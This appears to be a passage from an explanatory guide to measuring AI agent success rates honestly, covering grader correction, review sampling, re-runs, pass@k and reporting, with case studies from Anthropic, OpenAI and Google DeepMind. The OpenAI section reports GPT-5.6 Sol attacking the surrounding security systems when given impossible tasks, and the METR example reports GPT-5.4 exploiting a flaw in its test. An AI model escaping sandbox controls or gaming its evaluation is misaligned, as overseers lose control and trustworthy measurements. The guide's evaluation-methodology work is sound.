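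They also asked whether using the grading model gave a more precise estimate than the human votes alone. Their formula implies that, for a model with equal sensitivity and specificity, both must be above about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise, even with unlimited graded answers. None of the seven grading models they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, although one was on an easier benchmark. Human preferences are hard to predict. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with them only 68% of the time.

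PPI++ was the most reliable method in Fiedler's comparison, but it overestimated Gemma 3's lead in the biology case. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with a 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points. The true lead was 4.8 points, which is outside that interval.

More elaborate methods may add little to a well-designed sample. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, used datasets in which people had already judged every answer. They hid these judgements and revealed only the ones each procedure selected. Their simplest procedure sorted the answers into ten groups by the grading model's score, sampled each group in proportion to its size, and combined the human judgements. Using the scores again to correct this estimate reduced its mean squared error by only 1–5% in the main tests.

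They also used a first batch of human judgements to decide where to collect more. This reduced the error for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests on human preferences. For the 19 systems, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time. An evaluator without a statistician is therefore probably better off with the simple procedure.

### How many runs to check, and which ones

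The number of expert reviews needed depends mainly on how precise the estimate has to be, and much less on the total number of runs. At the error rates in the example, an evaluation of many thousands of runs needs about 220 reviews for an estimate within five percentage points at 95% confidence. Halving that margin takes about four times as many reviews. Sampling saves much less reviewing in a small evaluation. For the 200 runs, a five-point margin would take about 104 reviews, more than half of the total.

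For a fixed number of reviews, the most precise estimate comes from sampling each group in proportion to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of the group's runs that are correct. The square root is largest when p is one half. In the example, this splits 60 reviews into 41 passes and 19 failures. An evaluator who doesn't know p in advance can sample in proportion to group size alone, here 36 and 24, and lose almost no precision.

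Checking for successes that were wrongly graded as failures requires a much larger sample when they are rare. Suppose a grading model rejects 9,900 of 10,000 attempted cyberattacks, and 1% of the rejected attempts really succeeded. Those 99 missed successes could double the total, but a random sample of 20 rejected attempts would include none of them 82% of the time. Experts would have to check about 300 rejected attempts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

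Experts should not choose the runs they check. If they picked the 40 most convincing passes, they might find 38 of them correct. Extending that 95% to all 120 passes would give 114 successes and a total estimate of 61% instead of 49%. The evaluator can instead number the runs, have a computer draw a random sample, and save the draw before anybody reads a run. Mixing the passes with the failures and hiding the grading model's verdicts keeps those verdicts from influencing the experts.

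The evaluator should also fix the sample size in advance. If an expert stops checking as soon as the result looks good, the sample depends on the outcome. Most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assume there is no such dependence, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

A run that is hard to check has to stay in the sample, because replacing it with an easier one would again bias the sample, this time toward runs that are easy to check. Suppose that of the 40 sampled passes, experts find 30 correct and 6 wrong, and cannot decide about 4. Between 75% and 85% of the sample is then correct, so the corrected rate lies between 49% and 55% before the evaluator allows for sampling error.

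### What the evaluator may call verified

The correction changes the estimated success rate but not the status of any unchecked run. If the evaluator specified in advance that expert review would decide whether a run succeeded, the record after the audit contains the following.

| Status | Runs |
|---|---|
| Verified successes | 32 |
| Runs that experts checked and found incorrect | 28 |
| Unconfirmed successes: the grading model passed them, but no expert has checked them | 80 |
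| Runs that the grading model rejected and no expert has checked | 60 |

About 60 of the 80 unconfirmed successes are probably real, but nobody knows which, so a company that wants to install a particular patch from this group still has to have it checked. Reporting "98 verified successes" would be false. The evaluator should publish the count of 32 verified successes and, next to it, the 49% as an estimate, with its interval and the sizes of both samples.

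### Anthropic's estimate of 3,900 vulnerabilities

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) contains a large estimate of this kind. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for security flaws. By May 2026 the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 flaws of that severity.

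If the 1,752 checked reports had been a random sample, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 120 flaws either way. But Anthropic does not say the sample was random, and according to its disclosure dashboard, it prioritizes critical and high-severity findings. If the firms checked the most serious reports first, the rest may well have a lower confirmation rate. If we assume nothing about the unchecked reports, the total number of confirmed flaws could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544.

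The estimate also leaves out serious flaws that the model underrated. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of the model's 23,019 reports, so they can have seen only a small share of the 16,817 it rated medium or low.

Anthropic's earlier claim that the model had found thousands of severe flaws was an extrapolation from a much smaller sample of 198 manually reviewed reports, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. The reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of these, but Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that the false alarm rate in the model's unfiltered output remained unknown. The 89% is not the same measure as the later 62.4%, but the gap between the two is far too large to be chance, so the 198 reports were probably not typical of the rest.

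By 2 November 2026, the list had grown to 37,966 reports from several Claude models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%) as real. The 6,009 include flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic's dashboard lists the reported, reviewed and confirmed flaws separately, and does not apply the 94.2% to the 31,590 reports that the firms have not reviewed.

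## What running the test again can settle

If experts are too expensive, an evaluator may run the test again instead of checking the runs that have no verdict. Another attempt at the login task may cost less than two hours of an engineer's time. But it produces a new patch, and a verdict on that patch does not apply to the old one.

### Re-check, replay and re-run

There are three ways to go back to a run, and they answer different questions.

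| Act | What the evaluator does in the login task | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Re-check | Gives the saved patch to a second engineer | Whether that patch works, and so whether that run succeeded |
| Replay | Restores the program to its state before the run and repeats the agent's recorded commands | Whether those commands produce a working patch |
| Re-run | Asks the agent to do the whole task again | How often the system succeeds |

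A replay runs the logged commands again, and the agent makes no new decisions. This is useful if the evaluator has kept the log but lost the patch. The result applies to the original run only if everything the commands depended on is still the same, including the replies of outside services. If the replay fails, the original run may still have succeeded, because a file it downloaded may no longer be available. Only a re-check settles whether the original run succeeded. If the evaluator restores a saved state but lets the agent choose its next step, as in the milestone method, the agent is making a fresh attempt at the rest of the task.

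A re-run can give a different result even when the evaluator changes nothing. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models. The score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen. At temperature zero, which should remove the random choice of words, the standard deviation was still more than 1.5 points. The paper suggests that tools and timing may also cause variation. A published improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

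A re-check can reveal faults that a re-run would miss. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a test kit for a competition between coding agents built on Google's Gemma 4 models. In the first setup, a detail of the model's name caused the software to put an unintended label on the agent's tool results. Prompts rebuilt from the saved logs with that label matched the lengths in the server's records for 106 of 114 calls, while prompts rebuilt with the intended label matched for none. The success rates did not reveal the fault. In two comparisons, the faulty setup solved 3 and 5 of 24 tasks, and the setup on the competition's platform solved 4 in each.

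### The replacement trap

Suppose the evaluator in the running example discards the three unconfirmed successes and re-runs each one until the engineer reaches a verdict. Some of the new patches will again be too complicated to trace, so the evaluator discards those too. If the new runs resemble the old ones, 8 out of every 17 runs with a verdict will be successes. The expected result is:

(8 + 3 × 8/17) / 20 = 9.4 / 20 = 47%

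Dropping the three runs gives the same figure. Replacing them is worse in one respect, because the final record has 20 runs with 20 verdicts and no sign that any are missing.

If 80% of the unconfirmed successes were real, the true rate was (8 + 2.4)/20, or 52%. The replacement rule would give a rate about five points too low, even after 2,000 runs. In an extreme case, a system might produce 11 correct proofs that are all too long to check and nine short proofs that are wrong. An evaluator who replaced every unchecked proof until it had a verdict would end up with 20 failures.

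Replacing a run is harmless when its verdict is missing for a reason unrelated to the outcome, such as a power cut. Evaluators should still report how many runs they replaced and why.

Repeating only the failures raises the measured success rate. If a system succeeds 40% of the time and every failed run is repeated once, the evaluator will record success in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of cases. That is a correct estimate of how often the system succeeds within two attempts, but it overstates how often the system succeeds on the first.

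### At least once, or every time

Two measures describe the results of several attempts at the same task. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ.

An evaluator who has made n runs, of which c succeeded, can estimate both measures by looking at every possible group of k runs:

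pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. In the running example, there are 15,504 possible groups of five runs. If only the eight verified successes count, 792 of these groups contain no successes and 56 contain only successes.

| Runs counted as successes | Success rate of one run | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
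| 8 verified | 40% | 95% | 0.4% |
| 8 verified and 3 unconfirmed | 55% | 99% | 3.0% |

Counting the three unconfirmed runs as successes hardly changes pass@5 but makes pass^5 about eight times as high. An evaluator measuring reliability therefore has much more reason to pay for expert review than one measuring whether the system succeeds at least once in five attempts.

A simpler estimate of pass^5 is the observed success rate raised to the fifth power, which gives 1.0% for the eight verified successes. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this estimate is too high on average because it is the same as drawing groups of five in which a run can appear more than once. With only 20 runs, sampling error is a bigger problem than the choice of formula. Eight successes give a 95% interval of 19% to 64% for the success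 rate, which corresponds to a pass@5 of 65% to 99% and a pass^5 of 0.03% to 11%.

Pass@k is also a poor basis for ranking models when there are few runs. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ranked eleven models on mathematics contests using 80 attempts per problem, then checked how many attempts were enough to reproduce that ranking. For one contest, the average success rate needed about 44 attempts and pass@k about 70. The comparison somewhat favours the average, because the reference ranking was based on average success.

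Pass@k is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. An intruder knows when an attack has opened the server, but a company with five patches, one of which works, still has to find the right one. Some systems avoid this problem by choosing an answer themselves, for example by giving the most common answer among many attempts. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists xAI's Grok 3 Beta at 77.3% on a mathematics contest with one attempt per problem and 93.3% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. Unlike the 93.3%, a pass@64 score would also count problems where the right answer came up but lost the vote.

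One verified success is enough to show that a system can do a task at all. The running example has eight, so the three unconfirmed runs don't matter for that question. If there were no verified successes, the evaluator could review the three runs or run the test again. A verified success in a new run would answer the question, but it wouldn't show whether the earlier runs had succeeded.

The verifier has to be very reliable for this purpose. If it wrongly accepts 5% of failures, a system that can never do the task has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 runs.

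### A score that rose from 0.15 to 0.72

Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro show how much extra attempts can change a score. The company used five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that take a human specialist several hours. On each task, a score of 0 means no improvement on a poor starting solution, and 1 means a result as good as the reference solution by the task's author. Google DeepMind first reported an average of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts, and the average rose to about 0.72. (Google's model card gives 0.73.)

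In the recalculation, the model had 32 hours per task, divided into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Google DeepMind used the best run as the score in the four tasks where the agent could see its own score. This is reasonable because the agent could pick out the best result without help. In the fifth task, the agent could not see its score, so Google DeepMind used the average of the runs.

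The lower figure is closer to what a user gets from a single attempt, while the higher one is more relevant to whether the model could speed up AI research, because a laboratory can easily run 43 attempts and keep the best. Neither figure means much without the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them.

The number of attempts also has to be the same when an evaluator compares two models. In one of Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests, a model solved a challenge if at least one attempt succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts per challenge, while the other models had 10 to 30. A model that succeeds in 2% of its runs has an 18% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 64% chance in 50. Part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead could therefore come from the extra attempts. The pass@k formula removes this difference, because an evaluator with 50 runs of one model and 10 of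 another can estimate pass@10 for both.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have another reason to count a single success. Anthropic once planned to treat a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it expected that developers could easily raise a 10% success rate much higher.

### When to stop

An evaluator who can always run a test again needs a rule for when to stop. If the evaluator stops at the first success and divides one by the number of runs, a system with a true success rate of 40% will score 61% on average, because 40% of the time the first run succeeds and the system scores 100%.

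Stopping when the result looks good is just as misleading. Suppose a developer wants to advertise a success rate of at least 50%, checks the rate after every run, and stops as soon as it reaches that level. If the true rate is 40% and the developer is willing to continue indefinitely, the measured rate has an 80% chance of reaching 50% at some point, usually within a few runs. A developer who wants a low score can likewise stop as soon as the rate is low enough.

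The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. Hariri and colleagues propose a more flexible rule of adding runs until the interval around the estimate reaches a width chosen beforehand. For a system that succeeds about 40% of the time, a 95% interval of ten percentage points either way takes about 90 runs. This rule does not depend on whether the evaluator likes the result, but it stops sooner when nearly all the outcomes are the same. About 16 failures in a row would be enough for an interval of the same width, so an evaluator looking for rare successes should also set a minimum number of runs.

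Such a minimum matters because zero successes can look more conclusive than they are. If all n runs fail, the estimate of pass@k is zero for every k. The usual formula for the standard error also gives zero, as Milletarì and Kundu point out, although this does not show that success is impossible. The evaluator should report an upper limit instead. At 95% confidence, the limit on the success rate is:

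1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is roughly 3/n for large n. In Google DeepMind's tests of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could understand and use facts about its own situation, the model failed all 50 attempts at eight of the 11 challenges. The upper limit for each of those eight is 5.8%.

If an agent fails a task in all eight runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 31%. Nguyen ran an agent eight times on each of 128 programming tasks, and it failed all eight runs on 83 of them (65%). Many of these tasks may be far beyond the agent, but some may not be. An evaluator who called a task "impossible" after eight failures would mislabel about 43% of the tasks that the agent solves one time in ten, because the chance of failing such a task eight times in a row is 0.9⁸.

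Of the other 45 tasks, the agent always solved ten and sometimes solved 35. All the variation between repeats came from those 35. When the same agent ran the whole set again, its success rate changed by 1.17 percentage points.

Running a test again also lets an evaluator pick the luckiest result. According to Nguyen, one official score in the Gemma competition has a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks out of 58. A team that submitted the same agent ten times and reported the best score would gain about 2.3 tasks on average.

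Nguyen's own experiments used a safeguard against this kind of selection. Three changes to an agent each improved its score by 1.0 to 6.2 points in a first round. Each change then had one test on new tasks, under a rule fixed beforehand. Two of the gains disappeared (−0.35 and −0.39 points). The third was 4.10 points, but its p-value was 0.0405 and the rule required 0.025, so it also counted as unconfirmed. It would have been easy to rerun the third test until it passed. AI agents did most of the work on this project, including the checks, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

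### More runs or more tasks

Further runs of the login task would provide no information about other programs. Most evaluations use many tasks, and their results vary because the system may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, and because some tasks are harder for it than others.

Milletarì and Kundu separate the two. Suppose an evaluator picks M tasks at random from a large population and runs the system N times on each. Let pᵢ be the true success rate on task i, and let τ² be the variance of these rates across the population. The variance of the average success rate is:

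τ²/M + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / (M × N)

More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

In the example, the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the evaluator runs each of 20 tasks 20 times. The correct standard error for the average was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which is far too small. For tasks of this kind, the formula gives the following standard errors on average.

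| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 11.2 points |
| 20 | 5 | 7.6 points |
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 20 | Unlimited | 6.5 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

An evaluator who can do 400 runs and wants to know how well a system does on such tasks in general should therefore use 400 tasks, if that many are available. Repeated runs are better for measuring how reliable the system is on each task. They are also enough if the evaluator cares only about the 20 tasks in the example, where the standard error is then 2.0 points. The formula assumes the tasks are independent, but Nguyen found that an agent's results tend to be similar on tasks from the same software project, so 100 tasks from five projects provide less information than 100 from 100 different projects.

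Two systems with the same average success rate can have very different pass@k and pass^k scores. Suppose both average 50%. The first succeeds half the time on every task, so its pass@5 is 97% and its pass^5 is 3%. The second always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest, so both measures are 50%. The evaluator therefore has to calculate each measure for every task and then average the results across tasks.

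Milletarì and Kundu apply this to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after extra training, using about 500 tasks from five areas of business, such as banking support and retail. Training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 points, depending on the area. But the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same for both versions. Pass^k rose more noticeably. This suggests that training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already do. It may also have added some abilities that went undetected, since a nonsignificant difference is not necessarily zero.

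### When a re-run is impossible or is a different test

Sometimes a test can't be repeated on the same model, because developers retire old models and give new versions existing names. According to Google's model card, "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" first referred to a version from March 2025 and later to one from May. Somebody who repeated a March test under that name in May would have tested a different model, which scored 5 points higher on one programming test and almost 4 points lower on a mathematics contest.

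Outsiders may never have had access to the model. When Google announced that a version of its Deep Think system had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, it released only a variation of that system. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* covers the public version, which had no API, so Epoch had to do the evaluation by hand in the Gemini app. Repeating it 20 times would take 20 times as much manual work.

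The test environment can also change between runs. If a test asks an agent to find a flat on live websites, somebody may rent the right flat before the second run. Even when a test runs entirely on the evaluator's own computers, the results depend on how those computers are set up. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. An evaluator who repeats a test on a faster machine may mistake the effect of the machine for an improvement in the agent.

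A set of unpublished research problems, like those in First Proof, is a fresh test only until the solutions appear. After that, a model may have seen the solutions in training or may find them online, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model could have solved the problem itself.

Trials with people are even harder to repeat. The participants in the virus laboratory study by Hong and colleagues spent up to eight weeks learning the work, so by the end they were no longer novices. Repeating the trial would require new participants and another eight weeks, and by then the AI models might be out of date.

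Finally, a re-run may be possible but too expensive. UK AISI's *HiBayES* reports that having an agent solve a single task often costs hundreds of dollars in tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. At $200 per run, running each of 100 tasks 20 times would cost $400,000. UK AISI recommends statistical models that combine results across related tasks, which can reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs.

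### What to save

When a re-run is impossible, a later re-check depends entirely on what the evaluator has kept. In the login task, this should include at least the following:

- the submitted patch and a copy of the whole program after the run
- the complete log, with the agent's commands, the replies it received and the times
- copies of any web pages the agent used
- the exact version of the model, its settings and the instructions it received
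- the hidden tests, and the version, prompt and full replies of any grading model
- the engineer's notes, including which login routes nobody had managed to trace.

The last item saves a second engineer from starting again. If a task changes a database or server, the evaluator needs a copy of that system's final state, made before anything else can alter it.

The evaluator should also be able to show that the files have not changed. A *hash* is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Nguyen's software records eight hashes of the software environment, code, settings and model files, and starts a run only if they all match. Matching hashes show that the starting conditions are the same, but the agent may still behave differently the next time.

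How much outsiders can check depends on what the evaluator publishes. Nguyen released the results of every run but planned to withhold the baseline agent until December 2026 because the competition was still open. Until then, other researchers could recalculate the success rates but not repeat the runs.

### When a repeatable test still needs a middle category

If a test takes few resources to run and its verifier is quick, an evaluator may have little use for a category between success and failure. Suppose that in one of 20 runs, the computer crashes for reasons unrelated to the task and loses the patch before it can be tested. The evaluator can replace that run, note the crash, and report 20 verdicts.

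A middle category is necessary when somebody wants to use the result itself, such as a particular proof or patch. A new run settles whether the original patch is correct only if it produces an identical one, because a verdict on one then applies to both. A different, correct proof of the same theorem would show that the theorem is true, but not that the original proof is correct.

Checking the original run is necessary when success is rare. If a system succeeds once in 500 runs, an unconfirmed apparent success may be the only one the evaluator will see. Finding another would take 500 more runs on average, whereas an expert might determine in a few days whether the first was real.

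The category is also needed when checking is the difficult part. In the running example, about three in every 20 runs end in a patch that the engineer cannot trace in two hours. Another 200 runs would add about 30 such patches without reducing their share. Giving the engineer more time or using a better verifier would reduce it.

Statistical software can keep the category without turning it into a success or a failure. The method of Hariri and colleagues accepts any number of outcomes, such as correct, partly correct and refused, and estimates the probability of each. The evaluator still has to choose how much each outcome is worth. The number of categories also slightly affects the result, because the method by default adds one imaginary run to each. In the running example, the same eight verified successes give an estimated success rate of 9/22 (41%) with two categories, success and failure,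 and 9/24 (37.5%) with four categories, verified, unconfirmed, partial and failed.

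## Choosing the headline figure and keeping the record up to date

Most people who hear about an evaluation hear only one number. For the 20 runs of the login task, that number could be 40%, counting only verified successes, or 55%, assuming the three unconfirmed successes are also real. The right choice depends on what the evaluator is claiming.

An evaluator should rely on verified successes to claim that the system can do the task. Before claiming that it can't, or that it does so too rarely to matter, the evaluator should count every unconfirmed success as real and check whether the claim still holds. If the 20 runs had produced three unconfirmed successes and no verified ones, the evaluator could not claim either that the system can repair the program or that it can't.

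| Claim | Figure to lead with | Result for the login task |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do the task | Number of verified successes | 8, though one would be enough |
| The system succeeds at least this often | Verified successes out of all runs | 40% of these runs, or 19% after allowing for sampling error |
| The system succeeds at most this often | Verified, unconfirmed and unscored runs out of all runs | 55% of these runs, or 77% after allowing for sampling error |
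| The system is better than another one | The full range for each system | 40% to 55% |
| A particular patch works | The status of that patch | Verified for 8 patches, unconfirmed for 3 |

A developer therefore can't cite these runs as proof that the system succeeds less than half the time, even though its verified rate is 40%.

### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

In August 2026, OpenAI could not justify either claim about GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, defines a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

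On 7 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. The company had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". It said the evidence was now too strong to say that Astra couldn't carry out such attacks, but did not claim that it could. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

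The status changed on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical and described what the company had learned in the meantime. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

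However, the first condition for Critical requires "many" systems, and the announcement does not include how many systems the experts tried or how many attempts Astra needed. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the count, although they can see what kind of evidence changed OpenAI's mind.

The announcement also reports tests in which OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is reassuring, but the announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't tell how much a result of zero rules out.

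Counting unconfirmed evidence as real has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, and its new safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). These drawbacks are a good reason to settle the evidence quickly, but they don't justify treating it as a failure in the meantime. If that turned out to be wrong, a dangerous model could be released without safeguards.

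### Matching the test to the claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also starts from the claim. It distinguishes three kinds of claim and calls for a different test for each.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task | Give the system the best tools, software and budget that a capable user would reasonably have |
| One system outperforms another | Keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both |
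| A system's safeguards are good enough | Have testers mount the strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question |

The distinction is sound, even though OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models. A test that gives every model the same simple tools may compare them fairly but still greatly underestimate what each could do with better tools.

The playbook has no separate entry for the claim that a system cannot do something, but its advice on budgets covers part of this case. In a cyberattack test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a result as a lower bound on the system's ability. A claim that a system cannot do a task should therefore hold for the budget and tools that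 a determined user would have, as well as when unconfirmed successes are counted as real.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to report which apparent successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. Its example is METR's test of GPT-5.4, where the model's time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 hours when METR removed the runs in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test.

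Sometimes the test cannot support the negative claim. METR had to rely on other evidence when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, and said it had not changed any conclusions as a result. Readers need both statements to judge how independent the conclusion is.

### The risk of selective quotation

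Publishing two figures lets people quote whichever suits them. A company that sells the system in the running example could advertise 55%, while a competitor could tell customers that the system scores only 40%. If the task were a cyberattack, the same company might prefer to quote 40%. With a single figure, everyone would at least quote the same number.

But an evaluator who chooses that single figure after the runs faces the same temptation, and readers can't see it. It is better to name the primary figure, and the claim it is meant to support, before the first run. The evaluator still publishes the other figure, but anyone who makes it the headline has to explain why. Hong and colleagues did this in their laboratory trial, treating the more favourable analyses of partial progress as secondary results.

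Google's results on First Proof, a challenge of ten unpublished research problems, show why the choice of headline figure matters. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's mathematics agent solved six of the ten, according to a majority of the experts consulted. The team ran two versions of the agent and selected the better solution to each problem, partly using their own expertise. One version alone had four correct solutions, and the other had four plus a fifth on which the experts disagreed. The paper includes all of these results, but somebody who sees only "six out of ten" will probably assume that one agent did it in one attempt.

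An evaluator can prove that they chose the headline figure before the runs by publishing a hash of the plan beforehand and the plan itself afterwards. *HERA* (2026), a study of an AI agent that measures quantum devices, used a hash to seal two predictions before a second expert began grading the agent's claims. An evaluator could cheat by sealing several plans and revealing only the most convenient one, so the hash should be posted in public, where others can count how many there are.

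A third party can still quote one figure without the other. The evaluator can make that harder by putting both in the same short sentence, such as "8 of 20 were verified, and 3 more are unconfirmed".

### A results table

The full table for the running example shows how each outcome enters the lower and upper bounds on the share of runs that succeeded.

| Outcome | Runs | Rule | Counts towards lower bound | Counts towards upper bound |
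|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 8 | Passed the hidden tests, the search of the log and the engineer's review | Yes | Yes |
| Unconfirmed success | 3 | Passed the tests and the search, but the engineer reached no verdict in two hours | No | Yes |
| Partial completion | 4 | Missed at least one requirement but reached a milestone listed in advance | No | No |
| Unscored run | 0 | The tests crashed twice on the saved patch | No | Yes |
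| Disputed success | 0 | Passed the tests by a forbidden means | No | No |
| Failure | 5 | Missed at least one requirement and reached no milestone | No | No |
| Total | 20 | Every run appears exactly once | 8 / 20 = 40% | 11 / 20 = 55% |

In a report on many tasks or systems, the outcomes would become the columns, with one row for each task or system.

Some runs fit two categories. If an agent copies a published repair and the engineer can't finish checking it, the run is both disputed and unconfirmed. The evaluator needs a rule for such cases, or the category counts may not add up to the total. For example, the rule could be that "disputed" takes priority and a note records the missing review.

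The zeros belong in the table because they show that the evaluator looked for unscored and disputed runs. Without a separate category, a grading fault can easily be counted as a system failure. *Viva La Vida (2026)* describes software in which three language models check each mathematical proof. In one round, two of them found real errors. The third never gave an opinion because its connection failed, but the software stored "approved: false" for all three, which looked like a unanimous rejection. The proof was wrong, so the mistake did no harm that time, but a failed connection would have produced the same value for a correct proof.

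The second batch of First Proof had a similar gap in June 2026. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper about one of the systems tested, reports that the system submitted nothing for the sixth problem because OpenAI's servers repeatedly timed out. *RMA* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) later divided the system's ten problems into seven passes and three fails, so the timeout must be among the fails. Counting it as a fail is reasonable for a customer who needs ten proofs, but the timeout is weak evidence that the system could not have solved the problem. Listing timeouts in a separate column would serve both that customer and a reader who wants to know what the system can solve.

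Below the table, the evaluator should name the verifier and state how certain its verdicts are. *EIO-Agents* (2026) proposes a record that separates findings by a jury of language models from findings that a program has proved. In its three sample records, the jury reported 47 faults in the agents, and none is marked "proven", however many jurors agreed. The records also list 77 jury decisions as errors by the evaluator. For 70 of these, the only evidence was a quotation that appears in no source.

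The number of unconfirmed runs depends on who does the checking, so a table based on one expert's judgment could look very different if another expert checked the same runs. Two experts graded 212 items from the agent's claims in *HERA*. The first ruled 24 items unverifiable and the second 51, but only 8 items were on both lists. The first expert had marked 32 of the second expert's 51 as correct.

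For the login task, the lines below the table could read:

- **Verifier:** hidden tests, a search of the log by a named grading model, and two hours of review by one engineer.
- **Primary figure, chosen before the runs:** verified successes out of all runs, 8 of 20 (40%).
- **Range for these 20 runs:** 40% to 55%.
- **Range for the system's success rate on this task:** 19% to 77%, with at least 95% confidence.
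- **Status as of:** 3 March.

### A bad summary and a good one

A press officer might reduce the table to this:

> The AI system fixes the security flaw in more than half of cases.

This claim treats the three unconfirmed successes as real and generalizes from 20 attempts at one program to security work as a whole. It also leaves out the number of runs and the verifier. "The AI system fails 60% of the time" would be just as bad, because it counts the unconfirmed successes and partial completions as plain failures.

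A good summary is only a little longer:

> In 20 attempts to repair one login program, the system produced 8 patches that passed every check (40%). Three more passed the tests, but an engineer could not confirm them in two hours.

If the summary supports a decision about danger, the order should change:

> In up to 11 of 20 attempts (55%), the system may have completed the attack. Experts have confirmed 8 of these.

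### Changing the status of a run

The evaluator should eventually resolve the three unconfirmed successes. If a second engineer finishes the review in April, the evaluator should update the table and keep the old entry. Here is a record for one of the three runs.

| Date | Status | Reason | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Unconfirmed success | Found no fault in two hours, but had not traced the password-reset route | First engineer |
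| 14 April | Verified success | Traced every login route in the saved patch and found no fault | Second engineer |
| 2 June | Partial completion | Showed that the mobile app accepts an empty password after a reset, while the website refuses it | Third engineer, after a customer's complaint |

If the second engineer also verified one of the other two runs in April and rejected the third, the published count would go from 8 verified successes in March to 10 in April and then 9 in June, even though the system made no new attempts.

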